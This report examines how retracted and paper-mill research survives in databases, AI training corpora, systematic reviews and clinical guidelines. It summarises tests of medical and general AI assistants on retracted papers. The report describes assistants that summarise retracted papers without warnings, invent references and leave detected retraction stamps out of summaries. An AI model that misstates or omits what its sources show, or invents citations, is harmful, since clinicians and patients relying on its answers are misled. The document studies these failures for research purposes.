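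The choice of database also affects how many retracted papers a developer collects. *Indexing Retracted Literature* (2024) found more of them in OpenAlex, Dimensions, Scilit and The Lens than in PubMed, Scopus and Web of Science, which select the journals they cover. The difference came partly from withdrawn articles and conference papers, which the broader databases include more often, and partly from inaccurate labels.

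### How articles from predatory journals enter PubMed

PubMed has no label for articles from predatory journals, and one would be hard to design because experts disagree about which journals are predatory. Whether PubMed includes such an article depends on how it was submitted.

MEDLINE's committee judges each journal as a whole, which seems to keep out most of the worst ones. For example, MEDLINE covered only two of the journals in which ARDA sold guaranteed publication. PMC, the full-text archive, separately reviews journals that want to deposit everything they publish. A journal can pass that review without being in MEDLINE, and its articles then appear in PubMed as well.

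Individual articles can enter PMC without any review of the journal when NIH-funded researchers deposit their manuscripts there. The NIH requires these deposits so that the public can read research it has paid for, and excluding manuscripts because of the journal that published them would defeat that purpose.

Predatory journals have published at least 18,000 funded studies, by one estimate, but only some of those studies had funders that require a deposit in PMC, and not every author complies. Articles deposited under these rules are more likely than most in predatory journals to report real research, because a funder had to approve the project first. An assistant that searches PubMed cannot easily distinguish them from articles in carefully reviewed journals.

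### Copies, snapshots and passages

The deposited manuscripts also complicate retractions, because each is a second version of the article, outside the publisher's control. The same is true of preprints, copies in university repositories and files on authors' own websites. NISO asks publishers to consider notifying preprint servers and repositories but accepts that they may not know where all the copies are. It suggests that authors inform any other sites where they have posted the work, but an author whose paper has just been retracted may not want to.

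Free copies of retracted papers often lack a retraction mark. *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology* searched for retracted papers through Unpaywall and Open Access Button, two services that find free versions of articles. About 80% of the full texts were marked as retracted, close to the figure for publishers' own websites. SciSpace's free PDF of the retracted breast cancer paper also had no retraction watermark.

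Findings from these papers also pass into other texts that AI systems read, such as Wikipedia. Wikipedia editors can add a warning to a citation of a retracted paper, but *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) found no consistent or automatic way to copy the warning to every other Wikipedia article that cites the paper, and some corrections came years late.

Developers usually build a retrieval corpus by downloading articles in bulk. The collection then changes only if they download the articles again or check them against a current list of retractions. Research datasets often stay fixed on purpose, because teams can compare their results fairly only if they all use the same data. A fixed dataset does not record retractions that happen after its release.

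Databases can regularly check for retracted papers. Reactome, a database of the chemical reactions and pathways in human cells, runs scripts that compare its references with PubMed's labels and the Retraction Watch data. *The Reactome Knowledgebase 2026* reports that the scripts found 62 retracted papers among 39,806 references, and curators judged 51 of these unusable. The curators then reviewed 90 reactions that depended on retracted papers, revising 66 and removing 18. They also revised 108 written descriptions. This work required expert judgment, even though scripts had found the papers. Reactome had few retracted papers because its curators choose a small set of authoritative papers for each process, and a corpus that takes in everything would contain far more.

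Even an up-to-date corpus can lose an article's retraction status when software splits the article into passages. The word "RETRACTED:" is in the title, so a passage from the results section lacks it unless the developer attaches the title or the status to every passage. Converting a PDF to plain text may also remove the retraction watermark or scatter it through the sentences, as in Elicit's copy of one retracted article.

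The *Cureus* review shows how this could affect an answer. Suppose a corpus contains both the April article and the September notice, and somebody asks whether a small language model can triage patients. Many passages in the review match that question, but the notice does not contain the word "triage", so a keyword search would rank it low. If the search returned rows from the table, the word "[Placeholder]" might alert a careful reader or model, but the abstract and conclusions contain no such clue.

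### Retracted papers in a training dataset

Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, measured how many retracted papers are in peS2o, a public dataset of scientific papers that the Allen Institute for AI prepared for training language models. The dataset is the scientific part of Dolma, a larger training corpus. Gracia searched version 2 of peS2o, a fixed public release.

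The search used the Retraction Watch Database as it stood on 24 October 2026. Gracia selected 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022 and whose titles were unique and at least 30 characters long, and then looked for the same title and year in peS2o. This gave 12,651 matches. An initial check of 30 matches failed, with 25 correct, when the study's usual standard was 27. Gracia kept the matching rule and measured its accuracy on 150 new cases, of which 145 were correct:

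12,651 × 145 / 150 ≈ 12,229

The peS2o corpus therefore contains about 12,229 of the retracted papers, or roughly one in three of those searched for (95% interval 11,694 to 12,470). The share was about 48% in health and biology (about 8,831 of 18,553 papers) and about 17% in the remaining subjects. These are shares of the retracted papers, not of all papers in peS2o.

Gracia then examined 145 of the retracted papers in the corpus. For 115 of them (79%, interval 72% to 85%), nothing in peS2o mentioned the retraction. At that rate, about 9,700 retracted papers have no warning anywhere in the dataset. The true number today is probably higher, because the search left out papers retracted from December 2022 onwards, including the mass retractions of Hindawi papers in 2023. Many of those papers were already in print before then.

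Not all of these papers contain false findings. Among the matches, 27% had retraction notices that cited errors or unreliable results, and 22% had notices that cited paper mills or rigged peer review. Reused or altered images came up in 17% of cases and plagiarism in 11%. Another 10% involved publishing the same work twice, and 7% involved faked data. A notice can give several reasons. Gracia calculated these percentages after seeing the main results.

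Gracia also tried to count the papers in peS2o that cite a retracted paper after its retraction. The attempt failed because the corpus keeps almost no reference lists; only 3 of the 3,001 papers checked had one. The accuracy check reached 19 out of 30. Gracia repeated the measurement with OpenAlex, using a random sample of 400 papers that journals had retracted at least two years earlier.

OpenAlex held 397 of the 400. Works published a year or more after the retraction cited 212 of these (53%). The sample received 2,210 such citations, but 637 went to a single paper, and the median paper received one. *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors* reports a higher share, with 462 of 515 retracted papers (90%) cited after their retraction. Gracia's one-year gap probably explains part of the difference, since it leaves out most citing papers that were already in press when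 the retraction came.

OpenAlex had flagged 392 of the 397 papers as retracted, so in nearly every case the citing authors could have found out. Gracia tried to check how 32 citations used the papers but could confirm only 24, short of the required 28, because publishers' websites blocked much of the reading. None of the 24 mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the paper's results. Gracia presents these only as examples, but they are consistent with a larger count. *Continued use of retracted papers* reports that 94.6% of post-retraction citations in biomedicine did not mention the retraction. Some of the citing papers are reviews and guidelines, which can spread a finding much more widely.

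Anthropic's Claude did all the reading and classifying for the study, and other sessions of the same model checked the results. No person reviewed the retraction cases, so an error that Claude makes consistently could have gone unnoticed. Gracia wrote down the questions, methods and predictions in advance and recorded a fingerprint of them in the Bitcoin blockchain. For the retraction count, that record predates the first results. The study also lists its failed checks and the predictions that turned out wrong.

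Gracia has a commercial interest in the subject, having filed patent applications and co-founded Loxyn, which develops the study's measuring tool and sells knowledge tools to businesses. A finding that datasets lack corrections is good for such a company. But the main count is easy to repeat, because the list of retractions and the dataset are both public.

The count does not show that any model learned a false finding from peS2o or repeats one to users. The study's tests of model answers, including one on whether models use labelled passages, covered corrections to EU law, not medical papers.

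## How do discredited findings keep spreading through reviews and guidelines?

Even if a developer removes every retracted paper from a retrieval corpus, the assistant might still repeat those papers' findings, because other papers have already incorporated them. Doctors rarely read individual trials. They rely on systematic reviews, which collect the studies on a question by a stated method, and on clinical guidelines, which turn the evidence into recommendations. Many systematic reviews include a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several trials into one estimate.

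If a journal retracts a trial that a review included, the review normally keeps its old conclusion and its database record shows no warning. This is indirect contamination, the spread of an unreliable finding through a sound-looking paper that relied on it. Reviews are also convenient for an AI assistant because one passage can answer a broad question about a treatment.

### How one retracted trial changes a pooled result

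Suppose a review pools four trials of a drug meant to shorten hospital stays after surgery. The numbers are invented for illustration. A negative difference means patients on the drug went home sooner than those on a placebo.

| Trial | Difference in stay (days) | Standard error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| B | −0.1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| C | +0.2 | 1.0 | 1 |
| D | −1.0 | 0.25 | 16 |

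The standard error measures how uncertain a trial's result is, and larger trials usually have smaller ones. In the simplest kind of meta-analysis, each trial's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error:

pooled difference = sum of (weight × difference) / sum of weights

With all four trials, this gives:

(−1.6 − 0.4 + 0.2 − 16.0) / 25 = −0.71 days

The standard error of the pooled result is 1/√25, or 0.2. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result, from −1.10 to −0.32. The interval excludes zero, so the review reports a statistically significant benefit.

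The journal then retracts trial D because its author made up the data. The other three trials give:

(−1.6 − 0.4 + 0.2) / 9 = −0.20 days

Without Trial D, which had supplied 64% of the weight, the standard error rises to 1/√9, or 0.33, and the interval runs from −0.85 to +0.45. The drug might shorten stays by most of a day or lengthen them by almost half a day. The remaining trials are too small to show whether it works.

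An assistant that retrieves only the review would report that the drug shortens hospital stays by about 0.7 days and cite a meta-analysis of four trials. That answer would match its source, and checking the review's retraction status would not reveal the problem, because the review has not been retracted. To catch the problem, the assistant would need to identify the pooled trials, look up each one, and then redo the calculation or at least warn the user. Identifying the trials can be difficult because a passage from the abstract may give only their number, and some text collections, such as peS2o, keep almost no reference lists.

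### How often real reviews depend on retracted trials

Xu, Fan and colleagues did this recalculation for thousands of real meta-analyses in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (the VITALITY study, BMJ, 2025). They started with 1,330 retracted randomised trials in the Retraction Watch Database, traced 82,398 citations of them through Google Scholar and Scopus, and found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled data from at least one of the trials.

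These reviews contained 4,095 suitable meta-analyses. The researchers tried to reproduce each published result from the data in the review and succeeded for 3,902. They then recalculated these 3,902 results after excluding the retracted trials.

| Change after removing the retracted trials | Number of meta-analyses | Estimated share (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the effect | 392 | 8.4% (6.8% to 10.1%) |
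| Statistical significance | 692 | 16.0% (14.2% to 17.9%) |
| Both direction and significance | 218 | 3.9% (2.5% to 5.2%) |
| Either direction or significance | 866 | 20.6% (18.5% to 22.8%) |
| Size of the effect, by more than half | 659 | 15.7% (13.5% to 17.9%) |

The shares differ from the counts divided by 3,902 because the researchers adjusted for meta-analyses that came from the same review or shared a retracted trial. The result of the invented drug review would count as changed in significance and size, but not in direction.

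About four in five pooled results kept both their direction and their significance when the retracted trials were removed. Most of the meta-analyses contained only one retracted trial, and the median share of retracted trials was one in six, so the other trials usually outweighed it. The odds of a change in direction were 2.6 times as high in meta-analyses with ten studies as in those with 20 or more. Results on harms changed direction more often than results on benefits (11.6% against 8.0%), which matters for anyone who asks an assistant about side effects.

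Earlier studies disagreed about how much removing retracted data changes the results of meta-analyses. Bakker, Theis-Mahon and colleagues (2023), in *The relationship between methodological quality and the use of retracted publications*, cite one study of 229 meta-analyses in which removing the data made no significant difference, and another of 22 in which it changed the results of more than half. They also mention a meta-analysis that had reported fewer deaths among COVID-19 patients who took ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug. That finding did not hold after two publications were removed.

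The VITALITY percentages are better read as a measure of how heavily reviews depend on trials that journals have since retracted than of how often those trials had made a review wrong. Removing any trial can shift a pooled result, even if the trial is sound, and Xu and colleagues did not remove unretracted trials for comparison. Removing the retracted trials changed the direction of the pooled result in 8.5% of meta-analyses whose retracted trials had data problems, and in 8.0% of those whose trials journals had retracted for other reasons. It changed statistical significance in 15.7% and 16.0%, respectively. If bad data were the main cause of the changes, the first group should have changed more often.

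The 218 meta-analyses in which both direction and significance changed may also be unusual. The researchers treated meta-analyses that lost every trial to retraction as a special case, and gave one as an example of a badly affected result. There were 205 of these among the 4,095, so most of the 218 may be meta-analyses that were left with no evidence rather than ones whose results reversed.

Xu and colleagues estimate that a retracted trial contaminates about three systematic reviews on average. This average covers only the 312 trials that reviewers had pooled. The other 1,018, about three-quarters of the total, did not appear in any of the meta-analyses.

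### Why the reviews stay uncorrected

Most of the 847 reviews came out before any of their trials had been retracted. Half the trials were retracted at least 21 months after publication, and a quarter more than seven years after. But 324 of the reviews (38%) came out after at least one of their trials had been retracted.

Some of those reviewers may have finished searching before the retraction. *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* (2025), a study of retracted paper-mill articles, counted 124 citations made after retraction, only 13 of them more than 500 days after. Many of the other 111 could come from reviews that were already in preparation or in press. Cancer research was the most affected field.

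Authors and journals seldom correct reviews and guidelines that cited a trial before it was retracted. Bakker and colleagues summarise a study by Kataoka and colleagues of 335 such systematic reviews and guidelines. In 80% of cases, the authors had used the trial and never issued a correction. Another 11% had excluded the trial from the start, because of doubts about it or because it did not meet their criteria, and 3% later made a correction. An earlier study of 68 reviews by Avenell and colleagues identified 13 whose findings would change without a retracted paper. Only one of the 68 had led to a reassessment.

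Updating a review to remove retracted trials does not fix it permanently. Cochrane, an international organisation known for strict review methods, regularly updates its reviews. Xu and colleagues noticed that some updates had dropped the retracted trials, but journals later retracted others. Of the 68 reviews that contained the 218 most affected meta-analyses, 19 were Cochrane reviews.

Corrections on Wikipedia can also come years late, as Shi and colleagues found in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*. An editor may add a warning to a citation but leave the sentence that relied on the paper unchanged. If a developer then copies the article's text without its references, the claim enters the retrieval corpus with no warning.

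### From reviews to guidelines

Xu and colleagues then found 157 guidelines that had used at least one of those 68 reviews. Of these, 89 were formal clinical practice guidelines, and most of the others were consensus or position statements. The issuing bodies included the World Health Organization and the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an American alliance of cancer centres.

The researchers included any guideline that drew on an affected review, even if it did not use the affected result. One affected review, published in 2006, covered drugs for nausea after surgery. It pooled 19 trials comparing droperidol with granisetron, and patients on droperidol were 36% more likely to feel sick. Journals have since retracted 16 of those trials, and the other three show no clear difference. A 2014 American guideline cited the review but did not use this comparison.

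The same guideline did describe the safety of anti-nausea drugs as "well established", partly because of "valid meta-analyses". The review had also compared dizziness on droperidol and on a placebo, using eight trials, all of which journals have retracted. The guideline's general statement about safety may still be right, since it covers many drugs and rests on a lot of other data, but those eight trials can no longer support it.

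Retracted trials can also hide an effect. A 2014 review pooled four trials of letrozole and clomiphene, two drugs that stimulate the ovaries, and found no clear difference in the number of dominant follicles, the ones likely to release an egg. Without the one retracted trial, patients on letrozole had slightly more dominant follicles, and the difference was statistically significant. A 2019 Canadian guideline used the review when it advised against offering letrozole and similar drugs on their own for unexplained infertility, on the grounds that they were no better than clomiphene. More follicles do not necessarily lead to more pregnancies, so the new result does not prove the advice wrong.

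The 157 guidelines are therefore not necessarily mistaken. The count is also incomplete, because the researchers searched only for English-language documents and left out guidelines that cited a retracted trial directly. Their summary gives three guidelines for each badly affected review, but 157 guidelines for 68 reviews is an average of 2.3, unless many guidelines used more than one of the reviews.

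When a user asks about preventing nausea, an assistant may give a recommendation that cites a guideline, which in turn cites a review that pooled the retracted trials. The assistant could check whether the guideline or the review had been retracted and find no problem.

### When a citation is a criticism

The recalculations covered only reviews that had pooled a retracted trial's data. Many other studies count citations, and a paper may cite retracted work to reject it.

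In pharmacy, Bakker and colleagues collected 324 citations of retracted papers from 286 evidence syntheses (systematic reviews, meta-analyses, guidelines and similar work). All the citations came after the retraction, but only 20.4% noted it. The researchers also classified the tone of each citation, using automatic labels from scite, a citation-analysis tool, and correcting those they disagreed with. They rated 43.2% of the citations positive, 36.4% neutral and 20.4% negative.

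The better syntheses cited retracted papers much more critically. The researchers rated each synthesis with AMSTAR 2, a 16-question checklist for the methods of systematic reviews. Almost 70% were of critically low quality, meaning they had more than one serious weakness. These supplied 220 of the citations of retracted papers, half of them positive and 13% negative. High-quality syntheses supplied 22, of which 14 were negative and one was positive. Weak reviews are about as common in dentistry as in pharmacy, since a study of dentistry rated 68% of reviews as critically low.

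Even a positive citation may do little harm if the retracted result was correct. The syntheses cited papers retracted for ethical misconduct, such as plagiarism, positively 59% of the time, compared with 25% for papers retracted for falsified or manipulated data. So they more often endorsed papers whose results were more likely to be intact, although 25% is still a high rate for falsified work.

The best-known case of a paper cited mainly to criticize it is the 1998 *Lancet* paper by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues, which suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Ten of Wakefield's co-authors withdrew that interpretation in 2004, and the journal retracted the paper in 2010. Suelzer, Deal and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al*, read 1,153 works that cited it. They classed 838 of the citations (72.7%)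 as negative and 94 (8.2%) as affirmative. Just over half of the affirmative citations appeared before the 2004 withdrawal, and Wakefield was an author of 15 of the 94 works.

Most citations of Wakefield's retracted paper dispute it, but a reader who saw only the citation count would think it highly influential. Citing authors also became more likely to mention the retraction. From 2011 to 2018, 71.7% of citing works mentioned it or the earlier partial retraction, and in 2018 alone 88.5% did. *A qualitative and quantitative analysis of open citations to retracted articles* (Heibi and Peroni, 2021) found the same upward trend in a separate set of citations and reported that medical papers often made strongly negative statements about Wakefield's work.

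Few retracted papers are as famous as Wakefield's. Researchers who write about vaccines and autism can hardly avoid hearing that it was retracted, but most people who cite an obscure retracted pharmacology paper get no such warning. A single heavily cited paper can also distort a citation total, as one did in Gracia's OpenAlex sample. Raw citation counts probably overstate the harm more for notorious papers than for little-known ones.

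A critical citation may even help an assistant if the author mentions the retraction in the same passage as the claim. Suelzer and colleagues found 493 works that mentioned either Wakefield retraction, but 93 of them did so only in the reference list. Software that splits a paper into passages could separate the claim from that note.

### A network that sold authorship

All these studies start from retracted papers, so they miss unreliable papers that journals have not retracted. The Pharmakon Neuroscience Research Network produced many such papers. It appeared in papers from 2019 as an author's affiliation or a funder, but Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes it as an authorship-for-sale scheme with no real network of scientists behind it. Investigators discovered the scheme in 2022 after an academic complained on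 Twitter that one of its papers was plagiarised.

*Tracing high-profile attention to questionable research* (McIntosh, 2026) tracked citations of questionable work, using a dataset of nearly 2,000 publications. Policy documents cited 57 of them (about 3%), clinical guidelines cited 12 (about 0.6%) and patents cited 480 (about 24%). The patent figure is the largest but the least informative about patient care, since applicants often cite earlier work simply to show what already exists.

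It is unclear how many of those publications came from the scheme. According to Retraction Watch, each of the nearly 2,000 has at least one author who lists Pharmakon as an affiliation. But *Beyond Retractions* (McIntosh, Sinclair and Linacre, 2026) had found only 140 records containing the network's name in a January 2026 full-text search of Dimensions, a large research database. A year earlier, *How a Questionable Research Network Manipulated Scholarly Publishing* (McIntosh, Draux and colleagues) had also found 140.

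The larger dataset may include other papers by the network's authors, many of which could be legitimate. If so, some or all of the 12 publications cited in guidelines may have no direct connection with Pharmakon. The citations would still show that work by Pharmakon's authors reaches guidelines, but not that papers with purchased authorship do.

After exclusions, *Beyond Retractions* covers 120 publications linked to the network, with 312 authors in 40 countries. About a fifth of the organisations they listed were not academic, including hotels and private addresses. The papers appeared in journals from established publishers, such as Elsevier and Springer Nature, and had been cited 7,042 times. The network also advertised on social media for review articles, so some of the contamination may have begun in reviews.

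Selling a place on the author list does not make a paper's content false. The investigators also accept that some authors may not have known what their co-authors were doing, or even that their names were on a paper. Being exposed had little visible effect on most authors' careers. Of the 278 authors McIntosh traced, over 90% kept publishing after 2022, and 23% were linked to a grant.

It had little effect on the papers either. By late 2025, journals had retracted only three that mentioned the network, and the others had no editorial notice in Dimensions or Retraction Watch. A filter based on retraction status would remove those three but keep the rest, along with any review or guideline that relied on them.

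## Do medical AI assistants repeat these papers?

Medical AI assistants do repeat retracted papers, often without a warning. The rates in published tests vary widely, partly because researchers asked different kinds of questions. A question based on a retracted paper's conclusion leads the assistant directly to that paper, which a general question about the topic may never bring up. Nearly all the tests date from 2025 and used models that have since been replaced. They also provide little evidence about paper-mill articles or predatory journals.

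### Questions about a topic

Between June and September 2025, Labenbacher and colleagues tested the free versions of six general chatbots and three research tools on 15 retracted articles. Ten were the most cited retracted articles on Retraction Watch's list, including Wakefield's 1998 paper on the MMR vaccine and a 2020 trial of hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19. The other five were the latest retractions as of 23 May 2025. Thirteen of the 15 were medical.

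For each article, the researchers asked five questions:

1. What has been published on this topic? (They gave only the article's keywords.)
2. Which articles on the topic are relevant? (They gave the same keywords.)
3. Can you summarise this article? (They gave its title and authors.)
4. Has the article been retracted?
5. Why was it retracted?

The researchers asked each question twice and marked each answer right or wrong. An answer that called an article "controversial" without mentioning its retraction counted as wrong.

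| Tool | Retracted articles in topic overviews without a warning (of 15) | Articles with all five answers right (of 15) | Answers whose mark changed on repetition (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | 2 (13%) | 4 (27%) | 8 (11%) |
| ChatGPT 4 | 3 (20%) | 6 (40%) | 2 (3%) |
| ChatGPT 5 | 3 (20%) | 8 (53%) | 5 (7%) |
| Gemini | 3 (20%) | 6 (40%) | 12 (16%) |
| Claude | 6 (40%) | 7 (47%) | 12 (16%) |
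| Perplexity | 6 (40%) | 5 (33%) | 17 (23%) |
| Consensus | 6 (40%) | 0 | 19 (25%) |
| ScienceOS | 6 (40%) | 0 | 8 (11%) |
| SciSpace | 8 (53%) | 0 | 7 (9%) |

The first column of results covers questions 1 and 2, which are closest to what an ordinary user would ask. Every tool included at least two of the retracted articles in its overviews without a warning, and SciSpace included more than half.

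The researchers chose topics on which they knew a retracted paper existed, in most cases a very famous one. Most medical questions have no such paper, so the range of 13% to 53% can't be taken as the share of all answers that contain a retracted paper.

A tool also got credit if the retracted article did not appear. Copilot's low figure could mean that it screened out retracted papers, failed to find them, or selected other papers on the topic instead. Labenbacher and colleagues accept that they cannot separate these explanations. They later added a control group of articles that had not been retracted, and the tools found the correct article in up to 90% of cases. But they ran this check on newer versions of the tools, so it does not show what the versions tested earlier could find.

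The ranking of the tools is uncertain too. If two tools were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as the one between Copilot and SciSpace about one time in 20. That gap is the widest among the nine tools compared, and chance would produce at least one gap that wide among nine equally good tools more often. ChatGPT may also have had a small advantage, because ChatGPT 4 chose the keywords. The researchers asked three other chatbots for keywords, and any two of the four lists overlapped by 68% to 78%.

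### Questions about a particular finding

Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, selected 93 retracted papers on stem cells from PubMed and turned the conclusion of each into a question for ChatGPT-4o, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3. One question asked which study had concluded that exosomes, tiny particles that cells release, might help treat a brain cancer if they came from bone marrow stem cells carrying extra amounts of a certain microRNA.

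The correct answer to such a question is the retracted paper, so a model should name it, but it should also say that the paper was retracted.

| | ChatGPT-4o | Grok 3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that used a retracted paper (of 93) | 74 | 69 | 1 |
| Of these, answers that noted the retraction | 46 | 32 | 0 |
| Of these, answers that did not | 28 | 37 | 1 |
| Answers with an invented reference (of 93) | 5 | 15 | 82 |

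When they used a retracted paper, ChatGPT did not mention the retraction 38% of the time, and Grok 3 did not mention it 54% of the time. DeepSeek almost never repeated a retracted paper, but only because it invented a reference in nearly every answer, so counting retracted papers alone would make it look like the safest of the three.

The figures above come from the study's table, which its text does not always match. In the text, the number of retractions ChatGPT noted is 47, a trivial difference. The number of retracted papers Grok 3 used is 53 in one place and 69 elsewhere. If the rest of the analysis is right, 69 must be correct, because Grok 3 and ChatGPT used 59 of the same retracted papers.

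Yao and colleagues repeated the exercise with 20 papers from the same journals and years that had not been retracted. None of the models wrongly described any of them as retracted. This is mildly reassuring for ChatGPT and Grok 3, although a model that wrongly flagged one such paper in ten would still have about a 12% chance of flagging none of the 20. The result is uninformative for DeepSeek because it invented references for all 20.

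The 93 answers may not be independent. Grok 3's answers became more detailed as a session went on, including about retractions, and this pattern restarted after each pause. Earlier answers probably influenced later ones, so a user who asked a single question might be less likely to get a warning. The study's methods section does not state whether the models could search the web, and a difference in web access could explain much of the difference between ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

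Some of the same researchers had published a smaller study earlier in 2025, with Gu as the first author, and later accounts of its results conflict. *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) reports that the researchers asked ChatGPT questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. Labenbacher and colleagues instead report that ChatGPT used retracted cancer studies without acknowledging the retraction in more than 70% of prompts. The magazine's account is probably more accurate, because it is more detailed and accompanies an interview with one of the researchers, but neither figure is reliable enough to use as a general rate.

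In June 2025, MIT Technology Review asked four tools questions based on the same 21 papers. Consensus referred to 18 of the papers, the Allen Institute for AI's ScholarQA to 17, Perplexity to 11 and Elicit to five. None of the answers noted a retraction. Elicit told the magazine that it removed papers OpenAlex had flagged as retracted, while ScholarQA had no automatic check.

Christian Salem, co-founder of Consensus, said that the company had lacked good retraction data until recently and had begun to use several sources, including Retraction Watch. When the magazine repeated its test in August, Consensus cited five of the 21 papers, down from 18. Other changes to the product could have contributed to the improvement. Labenbacher and colleagues tested a July version, so their poor result for Consensus may describe the tool before the new data had fully taken effect.

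### Famous and obscure retractions

A tool may recognise a retraction because many people have written about it. The librarian Aaron Tay explored this in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* by comparing a famous retraction with an obscure one. Judging by the models he tested, he probably made the comparison around the middle of 2025.

The famous paper appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2020 and was about mentoring and the later success of young scientists. Critics had discussed it at length, including in other journal articles. The obscure paper was also from 2020, and its journal retracted it in June 2021 after a reader spotted errors in the analysis. Hardly anybody had mentioned that retraction, apart from a Retraction Watch post and a PubPeer comment linking to the post.

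| Tool | Famous paper | Obscure paper |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Gemini Deep Research | Warning | Warning |
| Ai2 ScholarQA | Warning | No warning |
| Undermind | No warning | Warning |
| Primo Research Assistant | No warning | No warning |
| Elicit | Warning | Did not find the paper |
| SciSpace | No warning | Found the paper only with filters |
| scite assistant | No warning | Used the paper only when forced to |

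The Deep Research tools, which search the open web at length before they answer, found the Retraction Watch post about the obscure paper. Tay thinks ScholarQA's information about the famous retraction came from other papers that discussed it. No other paper mentioned the obscure one, and ScholarQA summarised it without any warning.

Undermind did the reverse, apparently because its entry for the obscure paper had the word "RETRACTED" in the title and its entry for the famous paper did not. The way a tool's records label a retracted paper can therefore matter more than how well known the retraction is.

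Three tools hardly used the obscure paper. Tay had to filter SciSpace's results by year and journal before the paper appeared. The scite assistant used it only after Tay built a custom collection containing it. Tay suspects that some tools rank retracted papers lower, and that the famous paper overcame this penalty because it had more than 40 citations. Tay acknowledges that this is a guess, and Elicit may not have had the obscure paper in its index.

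The scite results also show that an assistant's answer may omit a retraction label that is in a database. Scite's ordinary search marked the famous paper as retracted, but its assistant summarised the same paper without a warning.

These results cover only two papers, so any of them could have been different on another day. Labenbacher and colleagues concluded that tools handled famous and recent retractions equally badly, but included only five recent ones. Neither study used enough papers to settle whether tools handle famous retractions better.

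MSK Library tested AI tools on a newly retracted breast cancer paper about the drug tamoxifen. SciSpace failed to find the retraction notice, which had appeared in the same journal. Consensus listed the paper without a warning but linked to the publisher's page, where a red banner announced the retraction. Elicit showed the retraction in its plain-text copy and PDF of the paper, but not in its summary. Users of Consensus or Elicit could have discovered the retraction by opening the paper, but many people use these tools to avoid having to open papers.

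### Uploaded papers

Many assistants let users upload a PDF and ask questions about it. A doctor might upload an article that a colleague sent or one saved years ago. Many PDFs of retracted papers are not marked as retracted, so Tay tested what happens when a user uploads one.

Tay first uploaded a copy of the obscure paper that showed no sign of the retraction and asked for a summary. Google's NotebookLM answers only from the documents a user provides, so it could not have detected the retraction. ChatGPT, running the o3 model, could search the web but summarised the paper without a warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro also gave no warning, and the results for scite, Elicit and SciSpace were similar.

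Even when Tay uploaded a copy with "RETRACTED" in large letters across the page, the tools did not warn the user unless asked whether the paper had been retracted. Tay suspects that text-extraction software often misses the stamp. But if the tools can answer correctly when asked directly, then in at least some cases they could detect the stamp and left it out of the summary.

This was an informal test of one paper, and other files may give different results. However, the result matches Elicit's treatment of the breast cancer paper, where the summary left out the warning that was in the text.

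### Asking whether a paper has been retracted

A careful user might ask the assistant directly, as the last two of the five questions in the study by Labenbacher and colleagues did. The column for articles with all five answers right includes these two questions. ChatGPT 5, the best tool, answered all five correctly for only eight of the 15 articles. Across the six general chatbots, the figure was 40%.

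SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus did not get all five answers right for any article, though some of their answers may have been right, because one mistake was enough to fail. Labenbacher and colleagues point out that several research tools rely on fixed databases that the companies do not regularly update from sources such as PubMed. A tool that searches only the text of papers may also be unable to explain why a journal retracted one. General chatbots can often search news sites and blogs, where people discuss famous retractions.

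The researchers asked whether an article had been retracted only for retracted articles, so a tool that always answered "yes" would have scored perfectly on that question. The control group does not address this problem, because it covered only the two topic questions.

Konradin Metze and colleagues did measure false alarms in a different experiment, described in Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. They gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications and asked which had been retracted. The list contained 50 retracted papers by the anaesthetist Joachim Boldt, 50 of his papers that had not been retracted, and 32 papers by other researchers called J. Boldt.

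On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's intact papers and about 4.5% of the papers by his namesakes. This difference suggests that the chatbots relied partly on the author's reputation.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in an ordinary reference list. Suppose three papers in a thousand have been retracted, and a chatbot finds half of them and wrongly flags 4.5% of the rest. In a list of a thousand papers, it would find one or two retracted papers and raise about 45 false alarms. A user would have to look up every flagged paper and would still miss half of the retracted ones.

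Three months later, Metze and colleagues questioned seven of the chatbots again, using the original prompt and a shorter one. The chatbots now described some papers as "worth double-checking" or likely to be retracted, instead of giving a clear answer. Metze considered this useless in practice, though a hedged warning could at least prompt someone to check a database.

Searching can make a large difference to whether a model recognizes a retracted article. Thelwall (2026) found in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* that three models working without search denied the retraction of more than 80% of well-known retracted articles.

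### OpenEvidence

Doctors use OpenEvidence to make decisions about patients. The company reports that more than 40% of physicians in the United States, or about 400,000, consult it every day, according to *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of early evaluations. The review found only eleven eligible studies up to January 2026.

Labenbacher and colleagues tested OpenEvidence separately from the other nine tools because it covers only health care. According to their preprint's abstract, it answered all five questions correctly for 2 of 13 articles (15%). The published abstract gives no number but describes strong performance in topic overviews and low accuracy in identifying retracted articles. OpenEvidence therefore seems to have been better at keeping retracted papers out of its overviews, or at labelling them there, than at answering questions about them.

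With only 13 articles, the true rate of fully correct results could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 42%, so OpenEvidence may have been no worse than ChatGPT 4. The test also predates any changes the company has made since mid-2025.

In a much larger study, *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave OpenEvidence 150 standard prompts and analysed all 4,979 citations in its answers, an average of about 33 per answer. They confirmed no fabricated references and found attribution errors in three abstracts. Most of the references were recent and came from high-impact sources.

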